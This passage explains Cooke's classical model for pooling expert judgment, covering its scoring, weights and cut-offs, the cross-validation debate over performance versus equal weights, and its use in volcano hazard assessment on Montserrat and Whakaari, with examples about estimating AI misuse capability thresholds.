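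Twice the logarithm of the ratio is 2 × *N* × *I*. For a calibrated expert who answers many independent questions, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to one. Statistical accuracy, which any spreadsheet can calculate, is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a statistic at least as large as the observed one. A's statistic of 0.89 gives an accuracy of 0.83, C's 3.56 gives 0.31, and B's 15.01 gives 0.002.

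Hanea and Nane simulated the statistic and found that the chi-square distribution fits well with 100 questions but poorly with ten. Expert A, for example, has the best result possible with ten questions, so a calibrated expert will always get a statistic at least as large as A's. The exact probability is therefore 100 percent, but the chi-square distribution gives 83 percent.

The score also depends on the number of questions. If C had the same shares on twenty questions, C's accuracy would be 0.07 instead of 0.31, because bad luck would be a less likely explanation. To compare experts from studies of different sizes, analysts use the smaller study's *N* for both.

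### Information

The second score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analysts take the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true value, if they know it. They usually extend it by 10 percent of its width at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of this range that the expert's four bins cover, the information score for the question is

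*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

An expert's information score on a question is the relative entropy of their distribution with respect to one that spreads probability evenly over the whole range. Their overall information score is the average over the seed questions. When the answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts usually make the comparison on a logarithmic scale.

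A high score doesn't always mean a narrow range. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, experts estimate a percentage between 0 and 100. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, and quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. But quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, because that expert puts 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17.

### Weights and the cut-off

Suppose the information scores of A, B and C are 1.0, 2.5 and 1.6. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, divided by the sum of all three products.

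| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.0018 | 2.5 | 0.0045 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

B is the most informative expert but gets almost no weight. B's information score is 2.5 times A's, while B's accuracy score is about 460 times lower. This is typical, because accuracy scores vary far more than information scores. Among 322 experts in older studies from Delft University of Technology, information scores ran from 0.25 to 3.81. In practice, information scores mainly affect the relative weights of experts with similar accuracy.

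The classical model also has a cut-off, and an expert whose accuracy falls below it gets no weight. The cut-off is meant to encourage honest answers, because an expert who knows the formula might narrow her ranges to look more informative. If she reports her real 20 and 80 percent quantiles as her 5 and 95 percent quantiles, and her real beliefs are well calibrated, the true values will tend to fall in her four bins in shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Those shares give her an accuracy of 0.10 with ten questions and 0.006 with twenty, and the score keeps falling towards zero as the number of questions grows.

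With many questions, an honest, well-calibrated expert's accuracy score is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it clears a cut-off of 0.05 about 19 times out of 20. The dishonest expert's score eventually falls below any cut-off, and she then gets no weight, however high her information score. Without a cut-off, she would always keep a little weight and could increase it by narrowing her ranges further, because information scores have no upper limit.

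Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that an expert scores best in the long run by answering honestly, if the questions are independent and the information scores stay within fixed limits. With only ten questions, though, the expert in the example would still clear a cut-off of 0.05 almost half the time, so an organiser can't rely on the formula alone to keep experts honest.

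The proof works for any cut-off, so the analysts can choose the one that maximises the pool's accuracy times its information. To measure these, they score the pooled distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The invented panel has only three possible pools: everyone, A and C, or A alone. Dropping B would leave the weights of A and C almost unchanged.

Cooke tried searching directly for the weights that give the pool the best score, but on real data these weights often did not reflect how well the individual experts had done. He also wanted to discourage experts from tilting their answers toward the result they prefer.

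So far each expert has had one weight for all questions, called a global weight. Analysts can instead use item weights, which replace the expert's average information score with their score on each question. An expert who gives a wide range on one question then counts for less on it. This helps only if experts can tell which questions they know less about. In the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane reanalysed, item weights gave a more informative pool than global weights 57 percent of the time, but a more accurate one only 21 percent of the time.

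### Pooling one answer

Suppose the target question is the earlier one about how many of 1,000 groups of novices with an AI model would extort money from a small company. A answers 10, 30 and 80, B answers 90, 100 and 110, and C answers 20, 40 and 70. The lowest quantile is 10 and the highest is 110, so extending the range by 10 percent of its width at each end gives 0 to 120.

The analysts turn each expert's quantiles into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. Then they take the weighted average of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each value. For example, the probability of fewer than 30 successes is 0.5 for A, 0.02 for B, and 0.275 for C, because 30 lies halfway through C's second bin. With performance weights the average is 0.41, so the pooled median is above 30. The analysts find the median where the average reaches 0.5, and the 5% and 95% quantiles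 where it reaches 0.05 and 0.95.

| | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Average of distributions, performance weights | 11 | 36 | 80 |
| Average of distributions, equal weights | 13 | 56 | 108 |
| Average of quantiles, equal weights | 40 | 57 | 87 |

With equal weights, B's answer alone raises the middle value from the thirties to 56, but it hardly matters with performance weights or item weights. The item weights on this question are 0.63 for A, 0.005 for B and 0.36 for C. Whether B's answer should count for so little depends on how well ten seed questions predict an expert's performance on the target question, which the next section examines.

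### Averaging quantiles instead

The last row of the table shows a simpler way to pool. The analyst averages the three 5 percent quantiles, the three middle values and the three 95 percent quantiles separately, without constructing a distribution. The middle value is almost the same as before, but the 90 percent range is now 40 to 87 instead of 13 to 108.

Averaging distributions allows for the possibility that B is right and the number is around 100, and for the possibility that A and C are right and it is probably well below 80. Averaging quantiles gives a range whose width is the average width of the experts' own ranges, so the pooled range would be no wider if A, B and C had disagreed ten times as much about the middle value but kept ranges of the same width.

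The choice between averaging experts' quantiles and averaging their distributions matters most in the tails. With the same answers and equal weights, averaging quantiles gives a 5 percent chance of more than 87 successes, while averaging distributions gives a 34 percent chance. A regulator whose limit was 87 successes could accept the model using one method and reject it using the other.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves the general result. The variance of an equal-weight average of distributions is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. For two experts with means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂², it is

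(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)/2 + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²/4

Averaging experts' quantiles gives a distribution whose variance is never larger than the average of the experts' variances. Suppose two experts give bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 10. The average of their distributions has two peaks and a standard deviation of 5.1. The average of their quantiles is a single bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so it puts nearly all the probability on values that both experts consider almost impossible.

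Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) make a case for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They point out that the two averages have the same mean but the average of quantiles is sharper, which is better if the average of probabilities is wider than it needs to be. They also argue that the shape of the average of quantiles can make it the better forecast even when the average of probabilities is already overconfident, and they test both methods on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation.

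Cooke's data support the opposite conclusion for expert panels. He scored both methods on the seed questions of 49 studies. The equal-weight average of quantiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 28 studies and below 0.001 in 15. The equal-weight average of distributions fell below 0.05 in 2 studies and below 0.001 in 1. The comparison is fair because neither method uses the true answers to set weights. In a study of oil and economic growth, the average of distributions had an accuracy of 0.88, while the average of quantiles had an accuracy of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

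Averaging quantiles does work for estimating a value between two cases that the experts have already judged. In Cooke's example, experts have judged the spread of a pollutant 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and an analyst wants the distribution at 15 kilometres. The analyst would usually expect its uncertainty to lie between the other two. Averaging the distributions can make it wider than at 20 kilometres, while averaging the quantiles avoids this. An analyst could use the same method for an AI model whose test score falls between two levels that a panel has assessed.

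### When one or two experts get all the weight

A few extra misses can cut an expert's accuracy score by a factor of a hundred or more, so a small number of experts often get nearly all the weight. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels and found that one expert received all the weight in 15 of them.

Cooke and Goossens defend using a panel even when one expert receives all the weight, because "Zero weight does not mean zero value". In their view, the others usually have the same knowledge as the weighted expert, and adding their answers would only add noise. The unweighted experts also help to set the range for each question, and they show how far the result depends on who took part.

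That defence is weaker if the chosen expert was simply lucky with the seed questions. Calleo's *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 seed questions. With the cut-off that maximised the pool's score, the weight was as concentrated as if 1.2 to 1.5 experts had shared it equally. Without a cut-off, the equivalent number was roughly three to five. On new questions, the pools without a cut-off had errors 13 to 19 percent smaller than equal weights did, while the pools with the optimised cut-off gained little or nothing. Optimising the cut-off had probably overfitted the pool to the seed questions. These are simulations, but they suggest that analysts should publish the result without a cut-off next to the optimised one.

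Concentrating weight on a few experts is hardest to defend when the whole panel did badly. In the political violence panel from the previous section, where every expert scored below 0.001, the best cut-off, 0.000023, left 98.2 percent of the weight with the least inaccurate expert. Software for the classical model lets analysts make such scores less extreme by calculating them as if there had been fewer seed questions, which can spread the weight over more people. For a panel like this, Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice.

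### Leaving out one expert or one question

Analysts can check how much a result depends on any one expert by removing each expert in turn and recalculating. In the invented panel, if the information scores stay the same, removing A shifts nearly all the weight to C and raises the performance-weighted middle value from 36 to 40. Removing B leaves it at 36. The equal-weight pool is less stable, since removing B lowers its middle value from 56 to 37.

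Removing an expert can change the results even if that expert has no weight. On the target question, B's high answers stretch the range to 120. Without B, the range would run only from 3 to 87, and the information scores would fall from 0.36 to 0.11 for A and from 0.55 to 0.25 for C. The scores fall by different proportions, so the weights would change too. In Bamber and Aspinall's ice-sheet panel, only two experts had any weight. Leaving out either hardly changed the pool's accuracy, but leaving out a third expert, who had no weight, cut it from 0.7 to 0.3.

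Removing a good expert sometimes improves a pool. In a defence study that Hanea and Nane describe, three experts tied for the best possible accuracy, but a pool of all three did worse than each of them alone. Removing one particular expert restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlations between the experts' answers cause this, but they don't know which kind.

The second check removes one seed question at a time. Suppose the true value of one question fell in C's lowest bin and A's second bin. Without that question, both experts have counts of 1, 3, 4 and 1, and both have an accuracy of 0.73. C is more informative, so the weights switch to roughly 0.4 for A and 0.6 for C, reversing the ranking of the two leading experts. But the pooled middle value moves only from 36 to 38, because A and C gave similar answers to the target question. An organiser should look at how much the pooled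 answers change as well as how much the weights do.

Both checks revealed a problem in one of Cooke and Goossens's studies, in which five property professionals answered 16 seed questions about office rents in Dutch cities. One portfolio manager received all the weight, and removing any one of eight questions changed the pooled distribution about as much as the experts differed among themselves. This happened because the cut-off can only exclude experts from the bottom of the accuracy ranking. A pool of the first and third portfolio managers would have scored better than the first alone, but the pool could not include the third without the second, who was more accurate than the third. Removing one of the eight questions moved the third ahead of the second. When the analysts removed the second manager completely, the pool's accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.74.

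When a panel's seed questions may share a cause, Calleo's work suggests that the analyst can also recalculate the scores as if there had been fewer questions. If the ten questions in the invented panel were worth only five independent ones, B's accuracy would rise from 0.002 to 0.06, and the weights would become 0.45 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.48 for C. Calleo recalculated the scores in 45 published studies as if each had half as many questions. In 20 of them, more than 5 percent of the weight moved between experts, and in four, a different expert had the most weight.

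## Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Removing a single seed question can reverse the ranking of a panel's two best experts, so performance weights may not be stable enough to beat equal weights. Equal weighting also prevents one lucky expert from determining the whole result. Since 2008, researchers have argued about which method is better, mostly using the same collection of panels, and their answers depend a good deal on how they run the test.

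### Scoring a pool on its own questions

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 panels. They scored each pool by multiplying its statistical accuracy by its information, and equal weights had the best score in only one panel. The equal-weight pool was usually slightly less accurate and much less informative.

This comparison favours performance weights because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the result. The classical model also chooses its cut-off to maximise that score. Suppose 20 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. There is about a two in three chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right. An analyst who gave that person all the weight would score well on those ten tosses but would be no better at predicting the next ten.

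Cooke and Goossens acknowledged the problem. A fair test would compare the performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools on the target questions, but in their 2018 review, Colson and Cooke found only two studies out of 45 in which anyone had later collected the true values.

### Holding questions back

The usual substitute is cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the pool on the others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the classical model this way. He removed each seed question in turn, recalculated the weights, and used the new pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well about one time in five.

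In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but he preferred a different test. He took 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each, set the weights with one half of the questions, scored the pool on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 runs, winning both runs in nine panels and losing both in two. Chance would produce 20 or more wins about once in 200 times, though this figure overstates the evidence a little because the two runs on each panel are not independent.

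*The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) again removed one seed question at a time, this time with 40 panels. The classical model's score dropped considerably, and the model no longer clearly beat equal weights. Both the performance-weighted and the equal-weighted pools did significantly better than the best single expert. Lin and Cheng doubted that seed questions were worth the extra effort.

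Their data may be part of the explanation. Cooke compared the scores in an earlier paper by Lin and Cheng with the published ones and found large differences. For a panel on movable flood barriers, they gave performance weights a score of 0.06, while the database has 0.54. For six of their 28 studies, he couldn't tell which panel they meant. But Clemen's numbers had held up, so his weak result needed another explanation.

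Cooke's explanation is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates this with a coin. Expert 1 thinks it lands heads 80 percent of the time, and Expert 2 thinks 20 percent. The analyst weights them by how probable each one's forecast made the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails they have equal weights, and the pool gives heads a 50 percent chance. If the analyst removes one of the tails, Expert 1 gets four times the weight of Expert 2, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. If the analyst removes a head instead, the missing head also gets a 32 percent chance. Multiplied over all ten tosses, these chances give the results a probability almost 90 times lower than the original pool did.

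The bias is large in this example because the two experts are equally good. After eight heads and two tails, Expert 1 would have about 4,000 times the weight of Expert 2, so removing one toss would change almost nothing. So the bias probably explains part of Clemen's result, but it shouldn't matter much in panels with a clear best expert.

Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions into training and test sets in 62 studies. A panel with ten seed questions has 1,022 such splits. Performance weights did significantly better than equal weights overall. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, Cooke says that they win in 72 percent of studies when every split counts. Many of those splits are poor tests, though, because an analyst can't tell who is accurate from two training questions or tell two pools apart with two test questions.

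Colson and Cooke chose to set the weights with 80 percent of the seed questions. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight. For each choice, the analyst scores the pools on the remaining two questions, then averages the results across all 45. They applied this method to 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, which were better documented than the older ones. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of them, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. In the worst case for performance weights, a study of surgical procedures, equal weights scored higher for every size of training set, although performance weights had scored higher when the same questions were used to set the weights and score the pool.

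*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42. This is good evidence for the method in general, but weaker for any particular pool. In one ice-sheet study with 20 experts, eight received some weight under at least one training set of questions. Seven of those eight received no weight under some training sets and all of the weight under others.

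### Narrower ranges and slightly lower accuracy

Performance weights score better in these tests because they are more informative. Across the 49 studies, equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average statistical accuracy on held-out questions of 0.54, compared with 0.43 for performance weights. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, however, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative. In the combined score, doubling the information more than offsets losing a fifth of the accuracy. Someone who cares mainly about not underestimating a disaster might reasonably reject that trade-off.

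Equal weights do surprisingly well given how poorly calibrated most experts are. In the 49 studies, only 133 of 516 experts (26 percent) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, a level that a well-calibrated expert exceeds about 95 percent of the time. More than half of the experts in the 33 earlier studies scored below 0.005, but the lowest score of any equal-weight pool in those studies was 0.04. Overconfident experts often miss in different places, so an average of their distributions is wide enough to cover most of the true values.

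The advantage of performance weights depends mostly on the panel's best expert. Cooke and colleagues found that the combined score on held-out questions was typically 1.6 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. The ratio was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, and only 1.2 in the rest. Performance weights can add little when nobody on the panel is well calibrated. In about a fifth of the 33 studies, no expert's accuracy was above 0.05.

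### Whether the differences are only luck

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill. If their scores differ only by luck, it shouldn't matter who gave which answer. So for each seed question, the researchers randomly assigned the panel's answers to a set of invented experts, one answer each. They scored the invented experts, repeated the shuffle 1,000 times for each study, and compared the results with the real panel's.

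If only luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average accuracy would be higher than 95 percent of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It was that high in 20 studies, and above the median shuffled average in 42. Some experts are evidently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, although a few panels showed no sign of this.

This result doesn't also refute equal weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Analysts still have to measure the differences in skill between experts accurately with ten or fifteen questions. Even with many questions, two perfectly calibrated and equally informative experts will get different scores by chance, and in about a third of cases one will get more than three times the weight of the other. Performance weighting helps only if the real differences in skill are large compared with this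 noise. They often are, since the best and worst experts on a panel usually differ in accuracy by a factor of 10,000 or more.

Questions that share a cause also complicate the comparison with shuffled panels. An expert who is right about economic growth does well on every question that depends on it. Shuffling splits her answers among different experts, so scores will vary more in the real panel than in the shuffled ones, even if she was right about growth only by luck.

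### Better best guesses

The classical model's scores ignore how close the experts' median estimates are to the truth. Cooke and colleagues checked whether performance weights improve the medians anyway. They compared four ways of producing a single best guess. Their typical errors relative to the simplest method were as follows.

| Best guess | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' middle values, equal weights | 100% |
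| Middle value of the pooled distribution, equal weights | 78% |
| Average of the experts' middle values, performance weights | 70% |
| Middle value of the pooled distribution, performance weights | 63% |

When analysts pool distributions, performance weights reduce the error by about a fifth (second and fourth rows). The researchers apparently measured these errors on the same questions that set the weights, so the real gain is probably smaller. Cooke's reply to Clemen mentions an experiment from the 1990s that found no significant difference between performance and equal weights in this respect.

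Eggstaff and colleagues tested the weights on seed questions they had held back, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. Those predictions repeatedly reuse the seed questions from 62 studies, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

### From seed questions to target questions

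Cross-validation can show that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions about the same subject, but not that it carries over to targets of a different kind. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe were among those who raised this objection in 2015. An expert who has seen similar figures may give excellent ranges for last year's ransomware payments and still be far too confident about what novices could do with an unreleased AI model. Critics add that simple averages are hard to beat. Any error in estimating the weights makes the pool worse, and equal weights don't have to be estimated.

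Cooke and Goossens reply that the people who commission a study must judge whether the seed questions are relevant. They ask whether an expert who was overconfident and far off on those questions should have as much influence as one who did well. If nobody can find relevant seed questions, they would not use performance weights in that study. That frames the choice fairly, but it isn't evidence that skill on seed questions carries over to the study's other questions.

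Better evidence comes from the previous section's panel of property professionals, whose targets later became known. The panel, which was part of Cooke's half-and-half test, answered seed questions about published office rents, and 15 of its targets were rents of buildings that an investment firm managed. On those buildings, weighting by the seed questions gave a pool with an accuracy of 0.35 and an information score of 0.67, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for equal weights. However, Cooke and Goossens noted that the equal-weight middle values were a bit closer to the true rents.

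So skill carried over in this case, but only from some office rents to others. One panel can't settle whether it would also carry over to targets further from the seed questions, such as what would have happened without a certain technology.

Even without knowing any answers, an organiser can partly check whether experts' performance on the seed questions carries over to the targets, because information scores don't depend on the true values. In the property panel, the experts with the narrowest and widest ranges on the seed questions also had the narrowest and widest ranges overall. If an expert gives wide ranges on the seed questions and narrow ones on the targets, her seed score is probably a poor guide to how far to trust her there.

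### Who ran the tests

Cooke invented the classical model, maintains the database and co-wrote the two most recent large tests. Thomas Mazzuchi co-wrote both Eggstaff's study and the one with 49 panels. Two tests by outsiders, one by Clemen and one by Lin and Cheng, were less favourable to performance weights, although their method was harsher. It would be very useful for a neutral team to repeat the 80 percent test.

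Anyone can check these comparisons, because the data are public. Cooke's corrections have sometimes hurt his own method, performance weighting. When he reviewed code by Flandoli and colleagues, he compared two of their panels with results from Eggstaff's corrected code. The corrections lowered the score of performance weights in both. In a panel on Vesuvius, performance weights had narrowly beaten equal weights (0.377 to 0.365), but lost clearly after the corrections (0.231 to 0.380).

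Colson and Cooke left out the World Health Organization's 134 panels on foodborne disease because many of the same experts sat on several of them. The WHO experts answered remotely and did worse than the experts in the 33 studies, so Colson and Cooke's results may not apply to a panel that meets by video call.

Most of the tests also use the classical model's own score. Cooke gives an example with two forecasters who each state a chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second says less than 50 percent it never rains, and when she says more it always does. The quadratic score, a common alternative, rates the second higher, at 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke uses this to argue that the quadratic score doesn't reward calibration. But many people would prefer the second forecaster, because she can always tell which days will be wet. A pool that wins on one measure can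 lose on another, as SHELF and the classical model each did in the comparison on motor neurone disease.

### Choosing the weights

Performance weights are the better choice if there are about 15 or more seed questions, they closely resemble the target questions, and at least one expert scores well. The evidence doesn't support using performance weights if the whole panel scores badly or the seed questions come from a distant field.

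Equal weights also make sense when the seats on a panel represent different interests. European and American nuclear regulators chose panels this way for studies of reactor accidents and gave every expert the same weight. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the accuracy of the equal-weight pool is acceptable. An organiser needs seed questions to check that, and the pool's accuracy score was 0.05 or less in seven of their 45 panels. Seed questions are therefore worth writing even if the organiser plans to use equal weights. A full study takes one to three months of work, and leaving out the seed questions saves only part of that time.

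Analysts setting a capability threshold should calculate both pools to see whether the choice of weights matters. In the earlier invented panel, the 95 percent quantile is below 120 successful groups with either kind of weight, so the model passes if the limit is 120. If the limit is 90, it passes with performance weights and fails with equal weights.

The organiser should decide whether the performance-weighted or equal-weighted pool counts before anyone sees the answers, since a company that saw both results first could pick the one that lets it release the model. Cooke and Goossens ask all parties to commit to the method in advance, and anyone who later rejects the result has to show which rule the analysts broke. Where the possible harm is severe and the seed questions only loosely resemble the targets, a cautious rule is to act on whichever pool gives the higher risk estimate, though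 this will sometimes delay a safe model.

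## Elicited probabilities in volcano and earthquake decisions

Volcanologists have used performance weights during an emergency, when officials needed an estimate long before anyone could know which experts were right. They adopted formal elicitation after a damaging public quarrel.

In 1976, the volcano La Soufrière on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe became restless. An eruption on nearby Martinique had killed as many as 29,000 people in 1902, and the authorities were willing to do almost anything to avoid a repeat. They evacuated a large population for several months, but the feared eruption never came. Haroun Tazieff, a famous volcanologist, insisted that the volcano was only releasing steam, while Claude Allègre, who headed the institute responsible for monitoring it, backed the evacuation. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*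 (Aspinall, 2006) describes bitter recriminations among the scientists and a debilitating loss of credibility for volcanology.

The quiet outcome could not show who had judged better. A 10 percent chance of a deadly eruption might have justified the evacuation, and nine times out of ten there would still have been no such eruption. In 1994, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists use Cooke's classical model in future crises, and they had a chance to try it the next year.

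### Scoring the Montserrat team

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. It covers a third of the island, which then had about 12,000 inhabitants. Specialists from different fields came and went at the observatory and disagreed widely about what the volcano would do next.

In the first weeks, the organisers hastily wrote a small set of seed questions. One asked what percentage of volcano deaths worldwide were caused by pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill nearly everyone in their path. Another asked for the cost of a well-known evacuation. The organisers meant the questions to test how well people reasoned about hazards rather than how much volcanology they knew. Over the next decade, more than 70 scientists and technical staff worked at the observatory,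 and nearly all answered the questions.

This was a fairly weak test because the test questions were about past facts from a neighbouring field, while the target questions were about the chance of future events at one volcano. Hanea and Nane call such test questions a last resort.

With all the seed questions counted, the best-scoring expert had 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Aspinall recalculated the scores as if there had been fewer questions, and the ratio fell to 174 with half as many and to 27 with a third as many. The pooled distribution stayed about equally accurate but became less informative, because the lower-scoring experts' extreme values counted for more.

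Aspinall says that people with a stake in an elicitation often find more even weights easier to accept. That is a sensible reason to use them in an emergency, when panel members who feel ignored may stop cooperating, but it also lets the analyst adjust how much the weights differ. In a British study of dam safety, the analysts agreed with the study's owners that the best expert should get at most 100 times the weight of the worst. A limit like this should be among the rules that everyone accepts beforehand.

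Scoring everyone gave local technicians, who often had more direct experience of the eruption than visiting scientists, a say that a traditional hierarchy would have denied them. People also answered semi-confidentially, so they could give a frightening estimate without defending it in front of politicians. But many volcanologists were unfamiliar with probability as a degree of belief and were reluctant to learn a new technique during a crisis.

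### From scenarios to an exclusion zone

The scientists put their probabilities on an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever the eruption could take a different course. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the lava dome keeps growing for six months, a 20 percent chance that a growing dome then collapses, and a 10 percent chance that the resulting flow heads for inhabited land. The chance of all three is then 1 percent. The team elicited probabilities for an early version of its tree three times in the first 14 months, with forecasts for the next six months.

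In June 1997, a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. That December, a panel appointed by the British government made the first comprehensive assessment of the risk to life. A Scientific Advisory Committee took over in 2003 and usually met every six months. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes how the committee worked.

At each meeting, the committee estimated the probabilities of perhaps 10 to 30 scenarios over the next year, such as a large explosion or a sideways blast. The experts looked at monitoring data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes. Analysts used the classical model to pool their estimates, then fed the results into a Monte Carlo simulation, together with census data on where people lived. A forecast was valid only until the next significant event, because that event would change the conditions under which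 the experts had judged the probabilities.

The simulation produced two main measures of risk. Individual risk was a person's chance of being killed by the volcano within a year, given where the person lived, for example 1 in 1,000. The committee showed these figures on a scale alongside everyday hazards and dangerous jobs, which proved popular with the authorities. Societal risk was a curve showing the probability of at least one death, at least ten, at least a hundred and so on. The committee could draw a second curve for a larger exclusion zone to show officials how much moving the boundary would reduce the risk. It published a short summary and a full technical report within a few weeks.

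There were no agreed limits for volcanic risk on Montserrat or, according to Aspinall and Wadge, anywhere else, so the elicited probabilities informed decisions but did not trigger them. The observatory, not the committee, advised officials from day to day, and officials never formally explained to the committee why they moved a boundary. Few decisions, if any, can be traced to a particular piece of the committee's advice, although most were consistent with it.

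Donovan and Oppenheimer (2015) point out that land and identity can be closely linked on a small island, so scientists who draw a boundary and label an area unsafe also change what that area means to the people who live there. By 2014, only about 4,000 people remained on Montserrat.

### How the Montserrat forecasts compared with events

Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of the probabilities against what happened, using the Brier skill score, which weather forecasters also use. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs. The skill score compares the experts' Brier score with that of a baseline forecast, and it is positive if the experts did better.

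Of the 110 forecasts, 75 were critical to people's lives, and 83 percent of those beat an "uninformed" baseline. Such checks are rare. By 2014, no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they had allowed for, and the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. In recent years, several flows came far enough towards populated areas that they could easily have hurt people if officials had not restricted access.

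But the 83 percent figure is weak evidence of calibration. For a single yes-or-no event, a forecast beats the baseline whenever it is closer to the outcome. If the baseline is 50 percent and nothing happens, forecasts of 1 percent and 45 percent both beat it. When dangerous events are uncommon, a panel can often beat the baseline just by staying below it. A better test would be to check whether roughly one in ten of the events forecast at about 10 percent happened.

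The comparison also doesn't show that performance weights helped, since an equal-weight pool might have beaten the same baseline just as often. Aspinall and Wadge were also assessing work they had taken part in. The wording of a forecast could lower the experts' scores, too. If they forecast that a flow will cross a certain line and it stops just short, they score badly even though they judged the volcano well.

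### Eleven experts on Whakaari

*Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* (Christophersen, Deligne, Hanea and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot study at Whakaari, also called White Island, a small volcanic island off New Zealand that was a popular tourist attraction. The researchers adapted a Bayesian network that others had built to re-examine the Guadeloupe crisis. The network had 30 variables, including hidden processes such as rising magma and signs such as earthquakes and gas.

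Eleven experts estimated 120 probabilities in two half-days. They agreed well on only 22 questions. On 43, one or two people differed from the rest, on 17 the panel split into two groups, and on 38 the answers were spread very widely. Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the questions. The experts did not want to set a level at which earthquakes counted as frequent, so each used a personal definition, from more than 5 a day to more than 100.

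With equal weights, the experts' pooled chance of an eruption reaching beyond the crater area in a given month was about 28 percent. Individual estimates ranged from 3 to 81 percent. Four such eruptions occurred in the 210 months between 2001 and mid-2018, a rate of about 2 percent a month. If 28 percent had been right for a typical month, about 59 of those months would have had an eruption. Even the rate from 1976 to 2000, when the volcano was much more active, implies a monthly chance of only 14 percent.

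The researchers did not use seed questions because they lacked the resources to write them, and because it is hard to find questions with known answers that resemble the ones the experts faced, such as how likely gas emissions are to rise if magma is rising. They let the experts rate their own expertise, but weighting by these ratings hardly changed the results. The highest self-rating was only 1.76 times the lowest, while performance scores can differ by factors of thousands. Self-ratings are also a poor guide to how well people judge uncertainty.

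Two experts' answers show that the disagreement came mainly from their starting estimates. One put the monthly chance of a steam-driven eruption at 0.62 percent, rising to 1.4 percent if earthquakes became frequent. The other put it at 9.9 percent, rising to 25 percent. Both thought frequent earthquakes would make an eruption a little more than twice as likely, but their starting estimates differed by a factor of 16. A historical rate could have removed most of that difference. Organisers should therefore give a panel the base rate, if there is one, and ask the experts how far current evidence should move it.

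Christophersen and colleagues treated the numbers with caution and never intended the network for immediate use. The official forecasts came from a separate procedure.

### Before and after the 2019 eruption

From early 2013, GNS Science, the institute that monitored New Zealand's volcanoes, regularly elicited eruption probabilities for Whakaari to protect its staff. In November 2012, several of its employees had been at a vent on another volcano minutes before it erupted.

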